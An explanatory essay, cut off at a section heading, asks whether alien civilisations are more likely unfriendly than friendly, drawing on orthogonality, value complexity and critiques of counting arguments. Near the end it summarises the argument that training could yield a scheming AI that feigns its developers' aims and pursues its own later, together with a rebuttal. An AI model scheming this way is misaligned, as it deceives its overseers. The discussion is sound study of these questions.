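# Whether alien civilisations are more likely to be unfriendly than friendly

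## What would make an alien civilisation friendly or unfriendly?

Nobody has met or detected an alien civilisation, meaning a society of intelligent beings that arose somewhere other than Earth. Astronomers search for signals and a few projects have sent messages, but both efforts are young, and the lack of a detection so far settles little. Much of the debate about what contact would bring is about what the aliens would want. Contact might bring knowledge or help if they wanted roughly what humans want, but if they wanted something else, it might bring nothing or end humanity.

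One reason to think alien civilisations are far more likely to be unfriendly than friendly is that human values are a tiny part of everything an intelligent being could want, so a value system drawn at random would almost never match ours. No observation can test this yet. Every estimate rests on theory, mostly from evolutionary biology, game theory and the study of artificial intelligence, and on a single case, our own. Humans show that a technological species can come to care about strangers and even other animals, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens.

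### Friendly, indifferent and hostile

An agent's value system is the set of things it wants for their own sake, rather than as a means to something else. For example, most people want money for what it buys, but many of them also want their children to be happy as an end in itself.

A friendly civilisation gives real weight to human welfare or to what humans care about. An indifferent civilisation gives human welfare no weight. A hostile one wants to harm or remove humans, either for its own sake, perhaps out of cruelty, or as a means to an end, such as getting rid of a rival. "Unfriendly" covers both indifferent and hostile civilisations.

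Mere indifference can count as unfriendly because a powerful agent can do enormous damage without any ill will. People who drain a marsh to build houses have nothing against the frogs. The standard example in this debate is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined artificial intelligence (AI) whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry from an online forum about reasoning and AI, describes it as a machine that could destroy humanity even though its makers were competent and meant no harm. The entry opens with a line by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer whose ideas recur throughout the debate, saying that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but has other uses for your atoms. An alien civilisation could be just as indifferent to us, and anyone who counted only malicious civilisations would overlook it.

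An indifferent civilisation is dangerous to us only if it has the power to affect us and some reason to do things that would. One with no spacecraft, or one ten billion light years away, is no threat. Calling a civilisation "unfriendly" therefore describes what it wants, without predicting what it will do.

### Three questions under one word

People who ask whether aliens would be friendly tend to slide between three questions:

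1. Do aliens share our values?
2. Would they harm us?
3. Would a universe that they shaped be good by human standards?

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. The Europeans who colonised the Americas belonged to the same species as the Indigenous peoples and wanted many of the same things, including land, yet their arrival was a catastrophe for the Indigenous peoples. Shared values can even cause conflict when both sides want the same land.

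Aliens with utterly foreign values, however, might be harmless. A LessWrong wiki entry on alien values describes creatures that spend all their time building heaps containing a prime number of rocks. They would have almost nothing in common with us, but we would have little to fear from them as long as they had enough rocks at home.

Suppose the heap-builders settled every galaxy except ours and filled them with carefully counted rocks. Humans would have come to no harm, but almost everything outside our galaxy would be worthless by human standards. A different civilisation might push humanity aside and fill the space it took with friendship, discovery and art. That would be terrible for us, though many people would hesitate to call the resulting universe a bad one.

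### The Babyeaters and the Super Happies

*Three Worlds Collide* (Yudkowsky, 2009), a science-fiction novella, features two alien species for which all three questions have awkward answers. Yudkowsky says he wrote it partly to illustrate points in naturalistic metaethics, which asks what moral claims amount to in a world that natural science can describe. The story is useful because he describes its aliens in detail, but it is not evidence about real aliens, since he designed both species to suit his purposes.

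A human research ship travels to the remains of an exploded star and finds an alien ship already there. The aliens have left their shields down and send over what looks like a copy of their whole library. The humans read it and discover that the aliens, who are tall and crystalline, eat their own children. The children can already think and talk by then, and they protest.

In Yudkowsky's *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* (2009), a crew member works out how the Babyeaters' custom of eating their own young could have evolved. Their ancestors spawned hundreds of young in a season, as many fish do. They began a kind of farming when they were only about as clever as chimpanzees, and kept the whole tribe's young together in pens. Food was always short. Each parent gained by putting more children into the pen, but more survived overall if the adults ate some of them early. Tribes therefore punished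 any parent who hid a child or went easy on its own. The emotions that developed around this punishment later came to serve honour, friendship and loyalty as well, and the word for "good" came to mean, literally, to eat children. Advanced technology would eventually have let the Babyeaters bear only as many young as they could feed, but they chose to keep the sacrifice, which they regard as the central truth of life.

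The Babyeaters share some of our values, and more of them than the horror of eating children suggests. They love the children they eat and are loyal to their allies. They have also given up war among themselves, after a last war in which those who accepted the scientific method killed everyone who did not.

It is less clear whether the Babyeaters would harm humans. They saw the human ship first and did not fire. But some of their science fiction is about monsters that do *not* eat their children and have to be exterminated. Their ship is also much weaker than the human one, so the humans never learn what the Babyeaters would have done if they had been the stronger side.

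A species can be courteous to visitors and still be building a future that humans find unbearable. A universe of Babyeaters would almost certainly be such a future, because every world they settled would add to the number of thinking children who die slowly in their parents' stomachs.

A third ship then arrives, and its crew, the Super Happies, sincerely tell the humans that they love them and want them to be super happy. A single biological system carries both their genes and their thoughts, so they share minds when they mate, and they feel the pain of others as their own. News of the Babyeater children leaves most of the crew unable to work. The Super Happies rid themselves of suffering long ago and don't understand why humans have kept it.

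The Super Happies propose a settlement in which each of the three species changes to suit the other two. Babyeater children would become conscious only after the age at which their parents eat them. Humans and Babyeaters would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. The Super Happies would learn to enjoy more complicated pleasures, make art that humans like and acquire a sense of humour. To compensate the Babyeaters, humans and Super Happies would both bear extra infants and eat most of them shortly before they became conscious. The Super Happies expect the Babyeaters to refuse and intend to impose the change by force. When talks break down, they destroy the Babyeater ship. They think many times faster than humans and have far better technology, and the human crew conclude that humans could not stop them by refusing.

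The Super Happies easily meet the definition of friendliness, because they give great weight to human welfare. They share our concern for suffering, love and fair dealing, but they don't understand that people might reasonably want to stay as they are, pain included. They would say they wouldn't harm us, since everything they do aims at our happiness. The pilot of the human ship says that they mean to turn people into something inhuman. Both are describing the same plan, but they disagree about what counts as harm.

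People also disagree on the question about the universe. The leader of the human expedition thinks the altered humans would be a little less than human but would still have art, stories and love. Some readers commented that they would take the offer. In one of the story's two endings, the crew blow up a star, killing fifteen billion people, to cut the Super Happies off from the rest of humanity. One reader replied that the proposed changes did not seem bad enough to justify that. "Good by human standards" is a loose measure when people apply it so differently. It is clear enough to condemn the rock heaps and the Babyeaters, but less reliable for judging the Super Happies.

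### From Hawking's warning to "the space of unfriendliness"

In a television documentary in April 2010, the British physicist Stephen Hawking called contact with aliens "too risky". He thought that most alien life would be similar to microbes or small animals, but that advanced forms might be nomads looking for places to conquer and colonise (AP 2010). The Sunday Times reported that he wanted humanity to do all it could to avoid contact (Leake 2010). He pointed to humanity's own example as a sign that intelligent aliens could turn out to be beings best avoided (Heussner 2010). His best-known comparison was with Columbus, whose arrival in America turned out badly for the people already living there. He was still making that comparison in 2016, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *If aliens call, should we answer?*

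Hawking worried that aliens might be too much like us. A few months after the documentary, a contributor to LessWrong replied that he had picked the wrong danger. The contributor argued that a species capable of crossing interstellar space would probably have become more cooperative along the way, as humans would have to, and would have little need to come to Earth for raw materials. The real danger, in the contributor's view, was that even a decent species might build, on purpose or by accident, an immensely capable machine with an alien goal, such as a paperclip maximiser. Earth would matter to such a machine because intelligent life here might one day get in its way. In the post's example, humans who built a staple maximiser would be a serious threat to a paperclip maximiser.

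The post's author saw no reason to believe that human signals were more likely to reach friendly aliens than unfriendly ones, and used this as one step in an argument against sending any. This is consistent with the two kinds being equally likely, or with the odds being unknown.

A commenter under the post went further and wrote that "the space of unfriendliness is much larger than the space of friendliness", crediting the point to Yudkowsky. But the post was about probability, and it takes another argument to show that having more ways to be unfriendly makes unfriendliness more likely. Another commenter explicitly compared aliens to AI, saying that friendly aliens would be much rarer than unfriendly ones, just as friendly AIs would be. *Three Worlds Collide* also came up in the thread, as an example of how well-intentioned aliens could still bring about a result that humans would hate.

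One participant in the thread objected that aliens, if they arose by evolution, would probably lie close to humans in the range of possible minds, because a species has to cooperate, communicate, empathise and put off short-term gains before it can reach even a modest level of technology. The participant disputed the claim about values but granted the one about harm, adding that a species so close to us could still threaten our existence. How much evolution narrows the range of minds is a question for biology as much as for philosophy.

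## How does the argument from the space of possible values work?

The commenter who called the space of unfriendliness larger than the space of friendliness was compressing a longer argument. Yudkowsky wrote most of its parts between 2008 and 2011, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied another in 2012. Both were thinking mainly about AI. Put in terms of aliens, the argument has five premises:

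1. Intelligence does not fix goals. A species could be clever enough to cross interstellar space and still want almost anything.
2. The space of possible values, meaning the set of all value systems that some possible agent could have, is vast.
3. Human values are complex, so they fill only a tiny region of that space.
4. Near misses lose most of what matters. Values that resemble ours in all but one respect may still lead to a worthless future.
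5. Nothing aims an alien's values at the human region.

If all five hold, an alien civilisation's values will almost certainly not match ours.

This conclusion answers only one of the three questions, whether aliens share our values. However, premise 4 is also relevant to whether a universe they shaped would be good by human standards.

### Intelligence does not fix goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argued that intelligence does not guarantee kindness, though many people expect a very advanced civilisation to be wise and therefore kind. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, even making paperclips. He pictures intelligence and goals as the axes of a graph, at right angles ("orthogonal") to each other, on which nearly every point stands for an agent that could exist.

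Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends, which is useful whatever the end is. One of his examples is a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. If the machine became more intelligent, it would find better ways to count sand.

Yudkowsky's earlier fable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), makes much the same point. Its Pebblesorters resemble the builders of prime-numbered rock heaps described earlier. Their nearest evolutionary relatives can only make correct heaps of two or three pebbles, and sometimes make an incorrect heap of nine. The Pebblesorters make much larger correct heaps, which grow larger still as their technology advances. They infer that smarter minds make smarter heaps, and see no reason for the trend to break. But it would break with an intelligent creature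 that had no interest in heaps. Humans who believe that people have grown kinder as they learned more, and who expect advanced aliens to be kinder still, may be making the same mistake.

Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. Most combinations of intelligence and goals remain possible despite these exceptions.

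Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work about AI, presents a stronger version, in which an agent with a strange goal need not be twisted or inefficient. If aliens offered you a fortune to make paperclips, you could work out how to do it, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could work it out just as easily.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, defended a narrower thesis in *Arguing orthogonality, published form*. He first argued that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. He then argued that people who could build a human-level AI, or a superintelligence either directly or through other machines, could give it any of a very wide range of goals. Only the first claim applies to aliens, because nobody built them.

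Bostrom says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis implies that most combinations of intelligence and goal are logically possible, but not that a given combination would be easy to produce. The thesis therefore removes one reason for optimism about aliens, the idea that intelligence alone would make them good, without showing that strange goals are common.

### Objections to the orthogonality thesis

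Philosophers have an old reason to doubt that intelligence and goals are independent. If a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right, and nobody can sincerely believe an act is right without wanting, at least a little, to do it, then greater intelligence would change what the being wanted.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume would have rejected the second supposition, because he thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act and that a desire must already be present. If Hume was right, the objection fails. Philosophers still argue about whether he was, so Bostrom offers three replies that do not depend on it. An agent might have other desires strong enough to outweigh whatever its moral beliefs made it want. It might become extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs. Or its mind might work so differently from ours that it contained nothing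 we could call a belief or a desire.

A second objection is that some goals are irrational, so a fully rational being could not have them. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but answers that the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence.

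He replies similarly to people who believe in objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. Even if such facts exist, an agent might be a superb planner but lack whatever further ability is needed to understand them.

These replies succeed because Bostrom defines intelligence so narrowly. That seems fair for AI, since an engineer might build a system that can plan and do nothing else. It is less clearly fair for a species. Beings who build starships have probably had to teach their young, settle disputes and give one another reasons for what they do, so they may have the fuller kind of rationality that the objectors have in mind. If moral facts exist and motivate those who grasp them, many of the combinations of intelligence and goals on Bostrom's graph could be possible but never occur in any species. Whether intelligent species would arrive at the same morality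 is a separate and much harder question. Premise 1 therefore holds as a claim about which kinds of mind are possible, but it is little guide to which kinds exist.

### The space of possible minds

Bostrom compares Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, with Benny Hill, the British television comedian. Their brains had the same layers and types of nerve cell, and an observer with both brains on a table might not be able to tell whose was whose, even though Arendt and Hill seem about as different as two people can be. People exaggerate the differences between human personalities because they have no other intelligent beings to compare them with.

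In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), Yudkowsky draws the space of possible minds as a map. All human minds fit into a tiny dot. Around the dot is an ellipse of minds that might be much smarter than ours but still recognisable as people. A larger region holds whatever those people might grow into, and the rest of the map holds every other possible mind. He says two AIs might have less in common with each other than you have with a petunia, since you and the petunia at least share some molecular machinery that has hardly changed in two billion years.

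To illustrate the size of the space, Yudkowsky considers only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A trillion bits allow two to the power of a trillion combinations, a number about 300 billion digits long. A claim that all minds do a certain thing therefore has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one mind does it has that many chances to be true.

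Yudkowsky concludes that we should be wary of saying that all minds do something or that no minds do. The argument about aliens needs a claim about *most* alien minds, and the number of combinations does not establish one.

A large space of possible minds could still contain only a small range of values. Two minds could differ in many details of memory and perception and both want nothing except paperclips. The argument therefore also relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can go with intelligence. If that is true, possible intelligent agents vary in their goals about as widely as goals themselves can vary.

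### Human values as a long description

According to premise 3, human values are far more complicated than a desire only to survive. If human values were simple, they might still be common among aliens. A species that wanted only to survive, for example, would probably share that goal with many others.

Arbital's *Complexity of value* starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. The long list includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, fairness, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

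Someone might try to shorten the list by saying, for instance, that people want freedom only because it makes them happy. Arbital's test is to imagine an enormously powerful agent that wants only happiness. The agent would have little use for freedom, because it could produce a vast number of brains in a state of maximum happiness. If you would object to that future, you want something besides happiness.

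Happiness is hard to specify. In another of Arbital's examples, a programmer tries to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first suggests a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person living in a simulation. Each time, the programmer has to add a requirement that the AI could not have worked out from the earlier answers, such as that friendships should be with real people.

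Finding out facts seems to be different. Arbital suggests that it has a simple core: prefer simple hypotheses, and prefer ones that fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to find fruit and avoid poisonous snakes, and we later used the same abilities to work out the motions of the planets. If this is right, aliens with spacecraft would probably agree with us about physics, because good reasoners tend to reach the same answers. According to Premise 3, values have no such core. If so, agreement about physics would tell us very little about what the aliens wanted.

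Mathematicians measure this sort of complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, which they call its Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a million zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because one short line of code can print it. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* infers directly from the high Kolmogorov complexity of human values that an AI with random goals is highly unlikely to pursue them.

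There are 2^k descriptions that are k bits long, so if all are equally likely, each has a probability of 2^-k. The chance of picking a particular 10-bit description is 1 in 1,024, and for a 20-bit description it is about one in a million. Arbital gives the example of a description of worthwhile happiness that is 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, long. The chance of picking it would be one in a number with more than 2,400 digits.

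Only the bits of human values that an alien would need to share count towards k, and these could make up a much shorter description than human values as a whole. A full description of an alien's values might run to millions of bits, but many of them would be about things that make no difference to us, such as which smells it finds beautiful, and those bits could take any value without spoiling the match.

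Human values may also be easier to compress than they look. Arbital argues that they are hard to compress because most long strings have no short description. Fewer than one in 1,024 of all 1,000-byte strings can be cut even to 990 bytes. But human values came out of a particular process, so they may not be like most strings. Arbital concedes that a fairly simple program might find something close to them by rerunning evolution again and again, discarding a hundred billion intelligent species to get one relatively similar to humanity. It sets this aside because no programmer could run such a program, and because running it would create and destroy all those minds.

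The possibility matters more for aliens because, if they exist, something like that program has been running on their planets. One species in a hundred billion is also a far higher chance than the 8,000-bit figure gives, and corresponds to a target of about 37 bits. Both numbers are only illustrations, but they differ so much because the 8,000-bit figure is for a draw from all possible descriptions, while the 37-bit figure is for a draw from the species that evolution produces.

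### Near misses

The argument so far allows that an alien species could be good company if its values came close to ours. Premise 4 is meant to rule this out. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost every human value except our dislike of repetition. It finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. Another mind has all the feelings that people enjoy but does not care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third mind makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he does not know whether this last case is possible.

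The LessWrong Wiki compares the situation to dialling a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. Arbital makes the same point with its 1,000-byte description, arguing that an AI with 950 of the bytes might produce none of the value rather than 95% of it.

Yudkowsky claims that more than one of these omissions would be this bad, not that all of them would. He says he would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings who pursue pleasures he can't begin to share. The range of values he would accept is therefore a good deal wider than "values exactly like ours", although he does not say where it ends.

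Yudkowsky restated his case in a conference paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011). Under LessWrong's announcement of it, one reader objected to his example of boredom, arguing that efficient agents do show boredom because they have to explore unfamiliar possibilities. Another reader asked whether that was like saying that they feel hunger whenever they need to eat. The disagreement is over whether exploring as a means to an end counts as boredom. An agent that explores only to find something good will stop when further searching is no longer worthwhile. Yudkowsky had argued in 2009 that most possible agents would do this and then repeat the best thing they had found, whereas people go on wanting new experiences even when the old ones were excellent.

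A further weakness is that each of these examples features a single mind that pursues its goals without limit. An alien civilisation might consist of billions of individuals who want different things and get in one another's way. If some of them lacked a value, its absence would then do less damage.

Aliens could also fail Yudkowsky's test and be friendly. A species that felt sympathy but never boredom might take excellent care of any humans it met, yet spend a million years repeating the same pleasant experience. Premise 4 is more relevant to the future such a species would make for itself than to how it would treat us.

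### Nothing aims an alien's values at ours

An AI company at least tries to give its product acceptable goals. It may fail, but the attempt makes success more likely than it would be by chance. Evolution on another planet involves no such attempt and no information about human beings.

People still tend to expect a match, and Yudkowsky's *Humans in Funny Suits* (2008) offers an explanation. He notes that aliens on screen usually think like modern English speakers, even when they are made of crystal. He suggests this is because we predict what others will do by imagining ourselves in their place. The method works on other people because human brains are so alike. Every known culture seems to have joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and to show each with the same facial expression. If we use the method on aliens, we predict what a human would do in their place.

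Yudkowsky imagines an alien watching a Marx Brothers film. It has never conceived of anything like a sense of humour, so it can't see why anyone would watch the film. He tells the reader not to pity the alien, since "you've never antled". Antling is his name for whatever aliens enjoy that we have never felt.

This is a good reason to distrust our hunches about aliens, but it is not evidence that aliens are unlike us, because an unreliable method can still reach a true answer.

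Bostrom himself expects evolved aliens to be more like us than an AI might be. He would not be very surprised if a randomly chosen intelligent alien had motives related to food, injury, predators, reproduction or protecting its young. If it belonged to a social species, it might also be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and perhaps care about its reputation. An AI need not care about any of this. So premise 5 can be true in the sense that evolution has no target, even if evolution pushes many species in roughly the same direction.

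A commenter on the LessWrong post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* summed up the author's view as giving aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being nice and machine-learning systems a chance of about zero. On this reading, human kindness depended on a series of accidents, such as our ancestors needing to trade favours but not being clever enough to keep exact track of favours and kinship. The commenter found the argument unconvincing because it assumes that kindness is very odd and that other processes would seldom produce it.

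### A worked example with twenty features

Suppose, for illustration, that human values consist of twenty separate features, such as sympathy, curiosity and a sense of fairness, and that an alien species has a one-half chance of having each feature, independently of the others. The chance that it has all twenty is 2^-20, or about one in a million. This is the earlier formula 2^-k with k = 20, because each feature acts as one bit.

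Suppose any fifteen of the twenty would be enough. Of the 1,048,576 possible combinations, 21,700 contain at least fifteen of the features, so the chance rises to about 2%. If each feature has a chance of 0.9 instead of one half, an alien species has all twenty about 12% of the time and at least fifteen about 99% of the time.

| Chance of each feature | All twenty | At least fifteen | Three particular features |
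|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1 in a million | 2% | 13% |
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 42% | 34% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 99% | 73% |

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) gives a reason to look at the last column. He names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, after warning that any such list is a fool's errand. Losing any one of them, he writes, would eliminate most of the expected value of the future. But if an alien species had independently evolved just these three, "we might even want to be friends". If those three are enough, about one species in eight would qualify even if each quality had only a 50% chance of evolving. The commenter's 5% is roughly the chance of a species evolving all of four or five required qualities at the same odds.

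The example has so far treated the features as independent, but real ones probably come in clusters. Suppose half of all intelligent species live in close-knit groups and have a 0.9 chance of having each feature, while the other half live alone and have a 0.1 chance. Averaged over all species, the chance of any one feature is still one half. But about 6% of species now have all twenty, instead of one in a million, and nearly half have at least fifteen.

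The argument depends on assumptions about how likely aliens are to share each feature of our values, individually and in combination, and how many features they have to share. The size of the space matters much less than it seems to. Every row of the table has about a million combinations, yet the chance of a good enough match ranges from one in a million to 99%.

### The nest-builders of 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a fellow researcher on the dangers of AI, made the best-known recent version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book is about AI, but its fifth chapter opens with a parable about intelligent aliens who care deeply about the exact number of stones in their nests.

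*Orthogonality*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, continues the parable with a conversation between two of the birdlike aliens. One has said she would be surprised to find other aliens with a sense of humour, and her companion asks whether she thinks the nests they live in are just arbitrary. She says they are not, because their nature leads them to ask how many stones are correct, and it is true that thirteen are and nine are not. Aliens who pursue something else are not disagreeing with them about thirteen. LessWrong's wiki makes the same point about the paperclip maximiser, which does not disagree with us about what is moral but is not motivated by morality.

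*IABIED misc discussion thread*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes the book's conclusion from the parable. Yudkowsky and Soares write that most alien species would probably not choose a civilisation in which every home held a large prime number of stones, because "there are just a lot of other ways to be". They compare this to predicting that your next lottery ticket will lose. They say that most powerful AIs, if made by anything like current methods, would likewise not choose a future full of happy, free people.

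The parable lets human readers see a value system from outside. The birds find prime numbers obviously correct, but we can tell that almost nobody else will care about them. This is meant to suggest that our own values might look the same to the birds. The comparison is persuasive for a sense of humour, but less so for the protection of offspring, which helps a species survive in a way that counting stones does not. The passage about aliens also concerns species that evolved in roughly the way biological evolution usually works. Taken literally, it is a prediction about what evolution produces, and the number of other ways to be can support it only if evolution reaches a good many of them.

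Three AI developers, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), complained that the book relies on vague theoretical arguments, illustrated with long parables and analogies, instead of evidence. This complaint is weaker in the case of aliens, because nobody has direct evidence about them. But the example of the nest-builders only makes a low probability easy to picture, and doesn't give us a way to work out how low it is.

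The reader who started the LessWrong discussion agreed that a narrow target is easier to miss than a broad one, but said this doesn't mean that people aiming at it will miss. This is a fair reply on behalf of AI companies, but it doesn't apply to aliens, because nobody is trying to make them friendly to us. Another participant called the passage a "random potshot" fallacy and wrote that giving every possible mind an equal chance is only one way of turning possibilities into probabilities, and not a particularly realistic one. That objection applies to aliens as much as to machines.

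## Does counting possible values give a probability?

Even if all five premises are true and almost every possible value system is unfriendly, it doesn't follow that almost every actual alien civilisation is unfriendly. Nearly all possible orders of a pack of cards are jumbled, but manufacturers sort new packs by suit. Counting the possible orders gives the probability that a pack is jumbled only if someone has shuffled it well.

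### From a list of possibilities to a probability

Mathematicians usually define probability by a few rules that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. No probability is below zero. The probability that one of all the possible outcomes happens is one. If two events can't happen together, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains that these rules let people calculate new probabilities from old ones, but leave the first ones almost entirely open. For example, the rules allow a six-sided die to be fair or to land on six nine times in ten.

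The two dice differ in their measure, the rule that assigns a probability to each possibility or group of possibilities. The space of possible values is like the list of faces, so nobody can use it to work out what share of aliens is friendly without also choosing a measure.

When people have no reason to favour one possibility over another, they often use the principle of indifference, which gives each possibility the same probability. If a prize is behind one of three doors and you have no clue which, your chance of picking the right door is 1/3. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace similarly defined probability in 1814 as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones. The economist John Maynard Keynes later gave the principle its name.

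With doors, everyone agrees on what to count. With aliens, the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities:

| Possibilities that get equal probability | Chance that aliens are friendly |
|---|---|
| Friendly, unfriendly | 1/2 |
| Friendly, indifferent, hostile | 1/3 |
| Friendly, indifferent, hostile out of cruelty, hostile as a means to something else | 1/4 |
| Every description of values that is k bits long, if exactly one is friendly | 2^-k |

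Each row comes from applying the same principle to the same lack of evidence. The probability theorist Terrence Fine objected that someone who is truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is just as ignorant about the ways of splitting and combining them. Ignorance therefore can't be a reason to prefer one row to another.

The last row is the most detailed, but more detail doesn't make the cases equally likely. Someone who distinguished a thousand ways of caring about humans and only ten ways of ignoring or hating them would find that 99% of the list was friendly. Using strings of bits makes this choice harder to see but doesn't remove it, since somebody has to decide which value system each string stands for.

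Equal weighting also fails if the descriptions can be of any length, because the list never ends and the standard rules require the probabilities to add up to one. Giving each description a probability of one in a billion would make the first two billion add up to two, and giving each a probability of zero would make the whole list add up to zero. Under those rules, anyone who wants to include every possible value system has to give some of them more weight than others.

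### The cube factory

In the 1880s another French mathematician, Joseph Bertrand, showed that the principle of indifference can also contradict itself when the possibilities form a continuous range instead of a list. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen later gave a simple version of the paradox. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we know nothing else about it. What is the chance that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less?

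If every length up to one foot is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But a cube with a half-foot side has faces of 1/4 of a square foot, and the largest possible face is one square foot, so if every area is equally likely, the answer is 1/4. The same cube has a volume of 1/8 of a cubic foot, and the largest possible volume is one cubic foot, so if every volume is equally likely, the answer is 1/8.

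In general, if the nth power of the length is evenly spread, the probability of a small cube is (1/2)^n. This is about one in a million when n is 20 and about 93% when n is 0.1. Someone who can choose n freely can get any probability between zero and one.

The same thing happens with values. Suppose we score every species from 0 to 1 for its sympathy towards outsiders, and call it friendly if it scores at least one half. If the scores are evenly spread, half of all species are friendly. If the squares of the scores are evenly spread, three quarters are friendly, and if the square roots are evenly spread, 29% are. Nobody knows of a natural unit for sympathy, whereas length at least has a familiar one.

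Bertrand's own example was a straight line drawn at random across a circle. The puzzle asks for the chance that the line is longer than one side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The chance is 1/3 if we join two random points on the edge, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, applies this example to predictions about the goals of AI. It concludes that "random" means nothing in the puzzle until someone says how the line is drawn. It also compares a description of a mind in terms of its goals to a flat map of the Earth. Greenland looks almost as big as Africa on the Mercator projection, and a map of goals might exaggerate some regions just as badly.

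Physicists have met this problem in practice, and could not have solved it just by thinking about the possible arrangements. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states, and every arrangement is equally likely. If we count four arrangements (both in the first state, both in the second, and two ways of having one in each), the particles share a state half the time. If swapping the particles makes no difference, there are only three arrangements, and the particles share a state two thirds of the time. If they also can never share a state, the only arrangement left is one particle in each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the second way of counting is right for photons, the third for electrons, and the first for no known particle.

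Some philosophers still defend the principle. In *Simplicity and indifference* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a murder that only the gardener, the butler or the cook could have committed. Without more evidence, it would be unreasonable to be confident that the gardener did it, and Schwarz thinks some principle of indifference must explain why. *On the Principle of Indifference* (2012) argues that all the standard objections fail. *The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space* argues that the matter is undecided because nobody has proved either that a consistent mathematical version exists or that none can.

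The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to fix the principle of indifference by requiring that two problems get the same probabilities whenever we know the same things about both. This requirement sometimes leaves only one possible answer. But nobody knows which ways of redescribing an alien value system leave the problem unchanged, so we can't apply the requirement to aliens.

Some critics of the principle say that a person in complete ignorance should use a range of probabilities instead of a single number, perhaps the whole range from zero to one. In the discussion under *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a commenter tested this attitude with a bet. You win a billion dollars if a superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone, and you pay one cent if it does, in a world where you would only hear about the result. Anyone who accepts must think the chance of survival is more than about one in a hundred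 billion. The post's author conceded that being willing to bet revealed some probabilities, but would still have declined bets at close to even odds. That seems a sensible attitude to aliens too, because we may have grounds for rejecting a figure of 2^-8,000 even if we can't defend 30% over 60%.

### Counting would make machines unable to learn

The best-known criticism of counting arguments is *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (AI Optimists, 2024), by the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. It responds to an argument that Joe Carlsmith set out in a report on scheming, where an AI pretends to share its developers' aims during training so that it can pursue its own later. According to this argument, we should expect training to produce a schemer because a great many different goals could lead an AI to scheme, whereas an AI that behaves well without scheming needs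 fairly specific goals.

Belrose and Pope answer with a parody about neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large number of internal settings. Sometimes a network overfits, meaning it gives the right answers for its training examples but fails on new ones. Networks that work on new examples have to do something fairly specific with them, while networks that overfit can do almost anything. There are therefore far more ways to overfit, and by the same reasoning we should expect nearly every network to overfit.

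Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has more than 430 million digits. Researchers trained the network on only 992 additions. Almost all the assignments that get those 992 right get most of the others wrong. The network still learned to add numbers it had not seen.

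Tom Goldstein and colleagues made neural networks that fit their training examples but did badly on new ones, by rewarding them for mistakes on a second set of examples. In one case, these networks got nearly every training example right but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training, starting in the same region, found a network that scored 98.5%. Huge numbers of these bad networks exist, but ordinary training rarely produces one.

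Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference for the false prediction. They point out that it holds for coins and dice only because people make them that way. The principle fails even for a die if we count every angle at which the die could in principle come to rest, since it almost never stops on a corner. Belrose and Pope put the chance that future AIs will start scheming of their own accord at perhaps 0.1% or less.

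The parody is a good reply to the claim that an outcome is likely just because most possibilities lead to it. Bad networks were a larger majority than anyone has suggested for unfriendly value systems, and the prediction still failed.

### Counting programs instead of behaviour

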